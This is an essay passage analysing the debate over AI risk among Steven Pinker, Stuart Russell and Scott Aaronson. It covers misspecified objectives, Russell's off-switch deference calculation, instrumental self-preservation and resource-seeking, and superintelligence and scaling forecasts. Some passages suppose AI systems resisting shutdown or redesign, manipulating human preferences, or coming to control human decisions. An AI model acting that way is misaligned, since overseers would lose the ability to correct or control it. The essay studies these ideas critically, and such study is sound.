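Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook with Peter Norvig, stated the problem in general terms in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, his comment on Edge. The title refers to September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine" and, within about a day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In the passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell sets aside "spooky emergent consciousness" and names the ability to make high-quality decisions as the main concern. A machine with that ability will find very good ways of reaching whatever goal it has, even if that goal is slightly wrong.

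Russell's central claim, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), is that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it controls, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

For example, suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day among a greenhouse, a village well and a stream with fish in it. Giving *w* units to any of the three is worth 10√*w*, so each unit adds less value than the one before. The program maximises the total value of the uses its objective counts.

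| What the objective counts | Greenhouse | Well | Stream | Real value of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Greenhouse and well | 50 | 50 | 0 | 141 |
| All three | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 173 |

In the first row, the program takes even the last unit of water from the village. That unit adds only 0.5 to the value of the greenhouse and would have been worth 10 to the well, but the program's goal gives the well no value. The program isn't hostile to the village and hasn't made an arithmetic mistake. In the second row, somebody has noticed the problem and added the well to the goal, so the village gets its water, but the stream is still dry.

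Russell wrote "often" because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only if it competes with something in the objective or helps it. The program would not touch a well in the next valley, for example. Designers can add a rule, such as a minimum of 5 units for the stream, and the program will then leave the stream exactly 5 units.

The harm also depends on how much the program can do. If its pumps could divert only 20 units from the village, the greenhouse-only objective would leave the well with 80, and the owner might conclude that the objective was fine. With stronger pumps, the same objective would empty the well. A test on a weak system can therefore miss an error that matters a great deal in a strong one. Pinker, who is confident in testing, needs to account for this problem.

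Russell had known this line of thought for some time. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, his 2009 textbook already mentioned Yudkowsky and Omohundro by name. Russell agreed with Pinker that a machine has no ambitions of its own. In an October 2019 New York Times essay, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), he wrote that machines, unlike humans, "have no objectives of their own", so people give them objectives. Pinker found this reassuring, but Russell thought it left the whole burden on the people who write the objectives.

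### Pinker's objection, and whether understanding is enough

Pinker called the Midas scenarios self-refuting because they require builders who are brilliant but don't test what they build, and a machine that is brilliant but misunderstands a simple request. He held that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out from context what a speaker means. In his example, an AI that learns the concept of happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then tiles the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces would have failed at something a small child can do.

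The objection has some force. Early discussions of AI risk did sometimes describe a machine that sounded like a very literal computer program with enormous powers. A competent assistant asked to keep the water behind a dam at a steady level doesn't need to be told not to flood the town.

Bostrom had already replied to this argument in *Superintelligence*, four years before *Enlightenment Now*. A machine whose goal is to make people happy may understand that its programmers didn't have brain implants in mind. But they didn't give it the goal of doing what they meant. Knowing their intentions doesn't change the machine's goal, though it may help the machine predict when they will try to stop it.

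People are often in a similar position. Sexual desire exists because it led our ancestors to have children, and people who know this still use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood anything. Pinker, for example, wrote in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that he was childless by choice and that if his genes didn't like it, "they can go jump in the lake." The comparison is imperfect, since natural selection has no intentions for anyone to respect, but it shows that a mind can know what its goals were for without adopting that purpose.

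In his January 2019 reply to Torres, Pinker wrote that a machine built to pursue only one goal would be artificial but "not in the least bit" intelligent. He also argued that nobody would build one. No complex technology serves one goal at any cost, he wrote, and even his Cuisinart food processor has a safety guard.

The first half of this answer conflicts with premise 1 of the projection argument. If a machine that finds brilliant means to a terrible goal is intelligent, as that premise implies, Pinker can't also call it unintelligent because its goal leaves out what people care about. Intelligence does include the ability to trade one goal off against another, and the water program does that without error when it splits the water equally between greenhouse and well. But somebody has to specify that the fish count, and by how much, and being better at trade-offs wouldn't supply that information.

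Pinker's point about interpreting speakers is stronger. If engineers build a machine whose goal is to do what people mean, every improvement in its understanding will make it safer, and the genie stories will no longer apply. A machine that takes requests in ordinary language and has learned to please the people who make them may be close to this. The danger then lies in what the engineers rewarded during training. If they rewarded answers that people liked, for instance, they may not have accounted for whether the answers were true.

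That leaves the claim that nobody would build a dangerous version, which depends on what engineers do.

### The bridge that doesn't fall down

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker took this to mean that safe AI is simply AI. He also listed Russell among the experts who were not worried.

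Torres (2018) replied with *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter*, which goes through part of the "Existential Threats" chapter almost sentence by sentence. Torres accuses Pinker of taking at least two quotations "completely" out of context, attacking "a small village of straw men" and ignoring the scholarly literature. Häggström (2019) called the critique a crushing rebuttal, though slightly dry. Torres (2019) then published a shorter, angrier version in *Salon*, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, complaining of mined quotes and cherry-picked data on nearly every page.

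The quotations that Pinker defended in his reply to Torres came from the environmental writer Eric Zencey and a New York Times article. He said he had borrowed them as apt phrases and hadn't claimed that his sources agreed with him. By his account, Torres's complaint about Russell concerned the list of experts, not the bridge remark. People sometimes assume that the bridge remark was one of these mined quotes, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* did say that Pinker had "drastically misrepresented" Russell.

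The complaint about the list was justified. Russell had been warning about misspecified objectives since 2014, and Pinker concedes in his defence that Russell worries about poorly designed systems. Pinker replied that in the same article Russell had written of "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways in which people would manage the risks. But a doctor can be optimistic about treating an infection and still be concerned about it.

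Russell's other statements from those years show that his bridge remark was a call for change. He ended his 2014 comment on Edge by saying that aligning machines with human values is an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research, and that people have grounds for optimism *if* they understand this. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (Quanta Magazine, 2015), the interviewer put it to him that the goal of his field should be AI "provably aligned" with human values. Russell wanted AI researchers to make safety part of their ordinary work, as civil engineers do, who have a theory of loads and a long record of collapses to learn from. Pinker quoted his words correctly and conveyed their general sentiment, but treated them as evidence that AI researchers already worked this way.

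In his reply to Torres, Pinker accused Russell of a "two-step" common among people who spread fear of AI, in which they imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then point out that it needs safeguards. Some popular writing does this, but safety engineers also start by imagining a machine without a safeguard, to find out which one it needs. Pinker's charge would succeed against Russell if the required safeguard were as easy to make as the guard on a food processor, but Russell argued in his next book that it isn't.

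### *Human Compatible*

Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* came out in October 2019. Scott Alexander thought the book mattered partly because of who wrote it. In *Book Review* (2020), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he called it proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. In his view, Bostrom's book had filled that role less well because Bostrom is a philosopher.

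In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell answered the common reassurances one by one. He compared the plan to "just switch it off" to a plan to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares. He also addressed the argument that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions, an argument close to Pinker's view of intelligence as a set of gadgets. Russell thought a machine could still beat people at the things that matter, even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

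Russell's main answer to Pinker was to criticise how the whole field designs machines. In what he calls the standard model, people write down an objective and build a machine to optimise it. He thought this method was the mistake, since people can't write down everything they care about. Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* summarised his proposal as giving up on putting our goals into computers and having them work out our goals by watching how we behave. The machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, and it would start out unsure what those were.

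The uncertainty does most of the work. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues had shown this with a simple model of a robot and an off switch. Suppose a robot has a plan and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its owner would value the plan at +10 and a 40 percent chance that the owner would value it at −10. It can compare three options:

- Going ahead at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
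- Proposing the plan and letting the owner switch it off if the plan is bad is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by letting its owner control the off switch, because the owner has information that the robot lacks. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee doesn't have this reason to leave the owner in control.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. At 99 percent confidence, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so the robot will stop asking if the delay lowers the value of asking by more than 0.1. The calculation also assumes that the owner always judges the plan correctly. The argument for deference weakens if the robot has become certain of the wrong thing or has learned that its owner makes mistakes.

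The NZ Herald described Russell in 2019 as something of an outlier among AI researchers, critical of "denialism" in the industry and afraid that it might take a tragedy on the scale of Chernobyl to make people see the importance of control.

Pinker had told readers that the builders of AI would routinely give it common sense. Russell, who co-wrote the textbook those builders learned from, now said that its basic method was wrong.

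### The podcast of June 2020

Pinker and Russell spoke for nearly two hours on the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). They agreed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, wouldn't by itself produce general intelligence, and that the benefits of AI could be immense. They also agreed on premise 1. Russell traced it back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Pinker cited Hume, and called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction.

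Pinker and Russell disagreed when the host asked about existential risk. Pinker repeated that some scenarios assume a will to power and so confuse intelligence with dominance. Russell answered that he knew of no serious thinker on the subject who believed this was the problem, and that nobody was saying engineers would build alpha males. He referred to Omohundro's argument that a powerful optimiser with any finite list of goals will try to get more resources.

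Pinker has addressed the related argument about survival, although some of his critics say he hasn't. He described it as the claim that a system must maximise its own survival "at all costs" because it can't reach its goal if it doesn't exist, and he called this fallacious. His counterexamples were his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him dropping it in the toilet, and the honeybee, which dies when it stings because this serves the colony. The iPhone makes no plans, so it is weak evidence about a machine that does. The bee is consistent with the argument Pinker was attacking, because Omohundro and Bostrom hold that an agent protects itself only as long as this serves its goal. A bee whose goal was the good of the colony would still have a reason to avoid being killed while foraging. Pinker refuted only the claim that a system must preserve itself "at all costs", which Bostrom's version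 doesn't include.

Most of the remaining argument was about collateral damage. Pinker said that the scenarios all give a machine a single goal, which people don't do even with today's stupid artefacts. A car's designers want it to get from A to B, but they also fit brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He granted that a "super-optimizer" with one goal would be a menace, but again called it unintelligent. Russell suggested dropping the word "intelligent", since Pinker seemed to be using it for any machine that behaves as we want. If the word means that, there is no problem to discuss, but people still have to find out how to build such a machine.

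Russell also called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. A machine with many goals must still combine them to make a choice, which amounts to giving possible futures a single ranking. The question is whether that ranking matches people's own. A designer could list a thousand things that matter and omit a million more. Lists of human values don't include the colour of the sky, Russell said, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He suggested that if Pinker thought it easy to specify the right objective, he could write it out in his next paper, and Bostrom and others would look for the ways it failed.

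Pinker's example of a car with brakes and a muffler belongs in the second row of the table above. The example is more awkward for him than he noticed. Carmakers sold cars for most of a century before fitting catalytic converters, which American models generally got only in the mid-1970s, after decades of smog and a change in the law. Until then, clean air was one of the variables the design left out. Pinker could fairly answer that people did notice the smog and fix the cars, as his theory of a safety-minded society predicts. But they could do this because the damage built up slowly and cars don't resist being recalled.

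Pinker had also conceded much of Russell's point earlier in the conversation, on a different subject. Russell had mentioned a recruiting program at Amazon that rejected any CV containing the word "woman's". Pinker replied that if society wants to overcome past injustice, the trouble with a program that reproduces it is that people have given it the wrong goal, not that it lacks intelligence. Competent engineers at a rich company had misspecified the program's goal, which doesn't fit Pinker's later claim that a machine with a badly incomplete goal must be unintelligent.

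### What each said about safety engineering

Both men said they believed in testing. Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything, and to try to anticipate its failures. He conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. But he thought scenarios of flooded towns and involuntary cancer trials were too far from any reasonable failure to be part of ordinary safety work, especially when people called them "existential".

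Russell replied that testing often fails even on simple systems. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums in the early 1990s and missed a fault in division (Russell remembered it as multiplication). Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have caught it. It would be much harder to show that a powerful AI and the world together will develop in ways people are happy with. Testing for that would mean simulating the whole world and every way the AI might use it.

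He also thought that a culture of safety consists of talking about terrible failures. A nuclear engineer, for example, is allowed to ask what would happen if the molten sodium in the cooling pipes met the water on the turbine side. Trying to solve the problem without mentioning it reminded him of the party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

Pinker drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, the deaths at Fukushima came from the botched evacuation, and even Chernobyl killed a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels. He thought fear of nuclear power had done more damage than nuclear power itself, by keeping countries from a clean source of energy. He feared that alarm about AI would do the same, and would also occupy clever people who could be working on climate change or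 pandemics. Russell agreed that the loss of nuclear power did great harm, but he blamed the accidents, arguing that the public turned away because the industry hadn't paid enough attention to its risks.

Each account explains part of what happened. Public fear exceeded the measured harm, as Pinker says, and accidents set off much of that fear, as Russell says. Both accounts imply that a serious AI accident would be very damaging even if few people died, which is a reason for care whether or not AI could cause extinction.

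Pinker also mocked the argument that any tiny probability of extinction, multiplied by the enormous number of people who might otherwise live, justifies any effort to prevent it. By that logic, he said, people ought to worry about toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed toxic gerbils by the billion, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was a good idea. His argument rested on what companies were trying to build and didn't depend on a tiny probability.

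Pinker's best argument in the conversation built on Russell's point that nobody can test every way a machine might act, because the world is too complicated and people too unpredictable. Pinker pointed out that the machine faces the same world. If people's reactions are chaotic and knowledge comes only from slow experiments, then the machine can't foresee everything either, and it won't be superintelligent in the way the scenarios require. This argument is stronger against a machine that carries out a perfect plan at the first attempt than against one that merely decides better and faster than its opponents. Russell had described a general facing an AI that anticipates each of his moves, and that AI would only need to stay ahead of the general to beat him.

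Russell answered with an example from the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares corporations to machines with badly designed objectives. On this view, the fossil fuel industry has pursued profit without regard to the climate and has outwitted everyone who wanted it to stop. Pinker offered a simpler explanation. People like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage that burning them does to others. That damage, which economists call an externality, is also a variable that the objective leaves out. It grows so large because the people deciding how much fuel to burn don't count it, which is the reason Russell gave in 2014.

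By the end, Pinker and Russell were closer on the forecast than their reputations suggested. Russell didn't think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make the systems safe or restrict them severely. He thought superintelligence would arrive before the end of the century, but later than most of his colleagues predicted. Pinker said most of his assessment of AI agreed with Russell's, and that he mainly disliked the word "existential".

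They still differed over whether people already know how to make a very capable machine safe. Pinker thought they did in outline, because engineers build for several goals at once, test what they build and correct what goes wrong. Russell thought that nobody had any idea how to write down an objective good enough for a machine more powerful than its makers, and that researchers would have to abandon the framework of the previous 70 years to do so. He didn't claim to have solved the problem, and he raised a weakness in his own design unprompted. Human preferences change, and it might be easier for a machine built to satisfy them to alter them instead.

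Pinker's figures on falling accident rates can't settle Russell's question, because they come from machines that people could redesign after each failure. Russell asked about a machine that might prevent people from redesigning it.

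## Whether intelligence can be scaled up: Pinker and Scott Aaronson

Russell assumes that engineers may one day build a machine far more capable than they are. Pinker doubts such a machine could exist, because he thinks there is no general ability behind the separate skills that make up intelligence. If he is right, nobody needs to discuss a superintelligence's motives. The replies to the projection argument would also be much weaker, because a robot that plans to avoid being switched off is a threat to the world only if it can plan well about things beyond its off switch.

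Pinker remarked on a podcast that if Elon Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk answered on Twitter in 2018 that Pinker had confused the narrow AI in a car with general AI, which would have a million times more computing power and an open-ended goal. When Quillette asked Pinker about the distinction in an email interview, he replied that general AI "does not exist at present, and is probably an incoherent concept". He called it a sloppy extrapolation from the differences among human beings, and said that intelligence makes sense only relative to goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. He added that his other arguments would hold even for more powerful systems.

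He defended the idea at length four years later, on Aaronson's blog.

### As many intelligences as goals

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It wrote fluent paragraphs but made silly mistakes. Scott Alexander expected larger models to stop making them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former doctoral student of Pinker's, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, collected examples and doubted that increasing the models' size would fix them. Pinker and Aaronson debated the question by email, and Pinker then wrote an essay. Aaronson (2022) published it with his own response and Pinker's reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Steven Pinker's website (2022) listed the exchange on 27 June.

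Pinker treated the psychology and the engineering as separate questions. He thought GPT-3 failed as a theory of how people use language. It had trained on half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak quite well after three years. Children also need people and situations to learn from. Hearing children of deaf parents, for example, don't pick up speech from radio and television. He acknowledged that none of this shows that bigger models are a bad way to build useful machines, since an aeroplane doesn't have to fly like a bird.

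Pinker had been in a similar dispute before. Much of his research concerned regular and irregular verbs, and a 2022 New Savanna blog post, *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence*, suggested that this work gave him his taste for mechanisms. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to produce the past tense of English verbs. Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince analyzed its errors in 1988, among them "membled" as the past tense of "mail". They concluded that people apply a rule to regular verbs and memorize the irregular ones, and that a network of this kind had no way to represent the rule. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed in 2018 that newer networks learn the past tense far better. Those networks had a different design as well as more computing power, so the episode counts against arguing from a network's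 errors but does not show that size alone removes them.

Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" and defined intelligence by what it does, as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. A system's goals have to come from outside it, and no physical system has complete knowledge of the laws of its world. He concluded that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that engineers would go on producing "just better and better gadgets".

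The basketball example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A tactic suits one set of rules, but the same player can learn both sets, and can also drive a car and look after children, as a reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out. Pinker's own definition suggests why, since he explained "use information" as performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. These hold on a basketball court, in a laboratory and on a battlefield, so a system that got better at applying them should get better at acting in all three.

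Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever set out a normative model of general intelligence, meaning an account of what an ideal one would do. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published one in 2007. They rate an agent π by how well it does across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, including its rewards and therefore a goal. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. If there were only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scored 0 in the simpler one and 1 in the other would rate 0.031, and an all-rounder that scored 0.5 in both would rate 0.078.

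Without the weights, every logically possible environment would count equally, each agent's successes in some would cancel its failures in others, and all agents would tie. David Wolpert and William Macready proved such results, the "no free lunch" theorems, in the 1990s. Pinker's many intelligences would describe a world like that well, but the actual world has regularities that carry over from one task to the next. Still, nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's number exactly, it depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure descriptions, and it gives an engineer no plan for a machine. Pinker was wrong that no such model existed, but he could fairly say that Legg and Hutter's doesn't describe a mechanism.

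### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence either, so he gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what physicists knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein took ten years to get from the first theory to the second, which comes to less than four days at that speed. In principle, the program could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Anyone who accepts the computational theory of mind, as Pinker does, has to allow that this is possible.

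He then added simulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself, all running at the same speed and able to work with thousands of copies of one another. Ordinary humans would soon have little left to do except understand and carry out the results. If that counts as superintelligence, Aaronson argued, whether AI can reach it is no longer a philosophical question but an engineering one. He didn't expect anyone to build AI by copying brains, and he allowed that a reasonable person might think the field had made almost none of the progress needed.

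Pinker replied that speeding up a clever man's thinking would not make him a superintelligence, because "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to world government. Giving such advice in nanoseconds would not make a machine impressive. This is a fair point about omniscience, but Aaronson hadn't claimed that a machine would be omniscient. One of his readers remarked that it would be enough for a machine to produce special and general relativity in a couple of hours.

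Pinker also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a constant gain in speed hardly helps. Suppose each theory is a string of *n* bits, so there are 2^*n* of them, and a machine checks them all blindly. A thousandfold gain in speed is about 2^10, so it lets the machine check strings ten bits longer. If the original machine could check every theory of up to 60 bits in a century, the faster one could check every theory of up to 70 bits in the same time. If the true theory takes 200 bits, neither machine will come near it. Scientists succeed because they search the tiny part of the space where the truth is likely to be, and Pinker said that this depends on the quality of an intelligence, not its raw speed.

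Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein already had Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, in addition to the extra speed. Aaronson could have imagined a program with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he chose a sped-up version of a real person because he wanted to assume nothing that might be impossible.

Aaronson is right on the narrow point, because blind search was never part of his example. The remaining question is how much Einstein would have discovered in a thousand years. Davis suggested taking a stick-in-the-mud scientist of 1910, one who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin, and running him a thousand times faster. The result would probably be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis allowed that a faster Einstein might have produced his great papers of 1905 in a day, but he doubted that anyone could say how much more would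 have followed. The real Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that led nowhere. Aaronson granted that a millennium at his peak might have added little, but thought this a radical assumption. Davis's example also creates some difficulty for Pinker, because if Einstein had something besides speed that the other scientist lacked, engineers might be able to increase that too.

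Pinker's other reply still holds after Aaronson's correction. Scientists learn from experiments, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the physical processes in a particle accelerator or a clinical trial. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If thinking takes a share *s* of a project's time, and a machine does the thinking a thousand times as fast, the whole project runs 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/1000) times as fast.

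| Share of the project's time spent thinking | Gain from thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

So speeding up scientists a thousandfold "would not speed up science a thousandfold", as Pinker put it, unless the science consists entirely of thought, as mathematics nearly does. Aaronson had already conceded this in his example, in which the simulated Einstein waits an excruciatingly long time for human physicists to do his experiments.

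The limit is loose in some fields because people don't draw every conclusion from the data they already have. One of Aaronson's readers, Mateus Araújo, argued that the physics behind special relativity was complete by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have developed the theory 43 years early and general relativity 53 years early. Astronomers had also known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and explaining that orbit was general relativity's first success. But its best-known early test had to wait for the eclipse of 1919, and faster thinking couldn't have made that happen sooner.

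### Where the alpha male comes in

Pinker mentioned the alpha male only near the end of his answer to Aaronson. He argued that thinking of intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff that you can have in different amounts" has several bad effects, one of which is that it encourages people to imagine that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In 2015 he had used the alpha male to explain why a machine would leave its safeguards alone. Here he treated the fear of domination as a result of a mistaken theory of intelligence. On this account, people picture a scale that runs from animals through humans to machines, put the machine at the top, and give it human ambitions because they modeled the scale on humans.

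The two mistakes don't have to go together, however. Bostrom thinks machines can be more or less intelligent but warns against attributing human motives to them. Conversely, someone could imagine a narrow military program with a desire for conquest.

Aaronson answered in the comments under the post that a machine could be very dangerous if it merely had a vision of the world different from ours and the power to carry it out. Humans have caused the extinction of at least 900 animal species, and a wish to dominate them played a part in only a minority of cases. Usually the animals were in the way, or people didn't care enough to protect them. He thought that he and Pinker differed mainly over whether anyone would ever give an AI an open-ended goal, such as curing cancer, and wide freedom to act. Pinker called such goals "preposterously generic". Aaronson replied that the future is long, and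 asked how anyone could be sure that no organisation would do it.

He then supposed that Pinker was right, and that every future AI would have a narrow task, such as proving a particular theorem or writing a popular book about cognitive science. If each system did its task better than any person, nobody would have a good reason to leave a decision to a human, and humans would end up in what he called "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home". This would be a takeover only if people wanted to reverse it and couldn't. But the scenario weakens the argument that AI isn't dangerous because there are many kinds of intelligence. Narrow systems that together did everything better than people would be about as powerful as one general machine, if some person or program could coordinate them.

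Pinker thought his view made the real hazards of AI easier to see. A system built to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, one built to sort people may sort them unjustly, and one built to fool people may help crooks. He expected each hazard to need its own mixture of policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do.

### g, the pentathlon and Superman

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and friend of Aaronson's, then asked how Pinker's view fitted with his long-standing defence of g, the statistical factor that captures the correlation among people's scores on different mental tests. If g measures something real in people, she asked, why shouldn't it still make sense somewhat beyond the highest human scores? Aaronson passed the question on, and Pinker's answer appeared on 21 July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), along with Aaronson's reply.

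Pinker said that g was "completely irrelevant" to AI because it measures differences among humans within the narrow range they occupy. He compared g to a magazine's overall rating of cars, or to the total score in the pentathlon. A car with a better engine probably has better suspension and a better sound system, and good swimmers tend to be good at fencing and shooting, but you can't learn how an engine or a body works from those scores. He added that if superintelligence means enormous IQ scores, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

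He also noted, correctly, that a statistician can always extract a single main component from a set of correlated scores, so the size of the component matters. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the main component accounts for a share (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. The share is 10 percent for ten unrelated tests, which is no evidence of a common factor, and 37 percent for ten tests that correlate at 0.3. Even a large share doesn't establish the cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear when each test draws on many small independent abilities and the tests happen to share some of them.

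Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and would recognise a man who had all of them, but it doesn't follow that a single physiology could produce them all, or that athletes could gain them by taking more steroids. People do have machines that fly and machines that see through flesh, but each uses its own technology. He put superintelligence in the same category as miracles and perpetual motion machines, which people can define and even recognise but which aren't "physically realizable".

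Aaronson pointed out that this was a change of position. In June, Pinker had seemed to say that the idea of general intelligence had no clear meaning. In July he said that it had one, but that nothing would ever fit it. Aaronson said that by "coherent" he meant only that people could recognise the thing if they saw it, which is true of a perpetual motion machine but not of a square circle.

If the dispute is about what could physically exist, Pinker needs a reason why minds should stop near the human level. Known physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but Pinker named none that rules out a mind as far above von Neumann as von Neumann was above the average person. Aaronson gave reasons to think that humans are nowhere near the limit. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a small supply of energy all kept the brain small, and evolution did not select our ancestors for skill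 at algebraic number theory. He also asked whether Pinker meant that machines better than us at everything important were thousands of years away, or that they might come this century but would still be only tools. Only the second claim is about the machines' goals.

### How the predictions turned out

Aaronson had written in June that the engineering question, unlike the philosophical one, would become much clearer by the end of the decade. He listed signs to look for, including whether language models learned to reject absurd premises and whether they produced original mathematical proofs.

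Pinker's forecasts were hedged. When he considered whether every larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because enormous training sets would at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. The blunders were elementary. GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. In his 2026 reply to Pinker, Alexander noted that GPT-4 could do such sums and that GPT-5 could solve much harder problems. By Alexander's account, Pinker made a similar forecast in 2023, when he observed that the systems of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

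The forecast that silly mistakes would persist was mostly wrong, but it is less clear why the mistakes went away. Besides enlarging their models after 2022, developers trained them on people's ratings of their answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check, and connected them to web search and to tools that run code. Pinker had suggested in his essay that mechanisms such as a knowledge database and explicit reasoning might be needed, and these additions partly supply both. So the theory that size alone wouldn't remove the mistakes has held up better than the forecast that they would persist. The distinction matters more to a psychologist than to someone worried about takeover, who wants to know what the systems can do rather than why.

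He also wrote that nobody relied on GPT-3 for email, articles or legal briefs, except to show how convincing its imitations were. That was already an exaggeration in 2022. The start-up OthersideAI had been using GPT-3 to turn short notes into full emails since 2020, and other firms sold marketing copy that it wrote. By 2025 the claim was plainly out of date. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that writing accounted for about 40 percent of work-related messages to ChatGPT in June 2025. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked it to change text that the user had supplied.

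The record in legal work partly supported Pinker, because lawyers were using AI in earnest but it still made some serious mistakes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued several hundred such cases around the world. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks with and without AI. With OpenAI's o1-preview model, the students were between 34 and 140 percent more productive on most of the tasks, but their work contained more made-up material.

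In mathematics, events have gone far beyond what Pinker expected. Alexander repeated OpenAI's claim that one of its unreleased models had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. In October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI said the rest might contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Original proofs were on Aaronson's list of signs, and Pinker's point about slow experiments applies least to this kind of work.

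Whether progress has been exponential depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into its Capabilities Index. It estimates a model's score on a benchmark with a formula of this form:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, a model ten points better scores 73 percent, and one twenty points better scores 88 percent.

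Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a capability score of 125.8 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. The scores rose fairly steadily, and faster from 2024. But each added point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so those odds grew exponentially. Whether the scores support Pinker's 2023 remark therefore depends on whether progress is measured in points or in odds.

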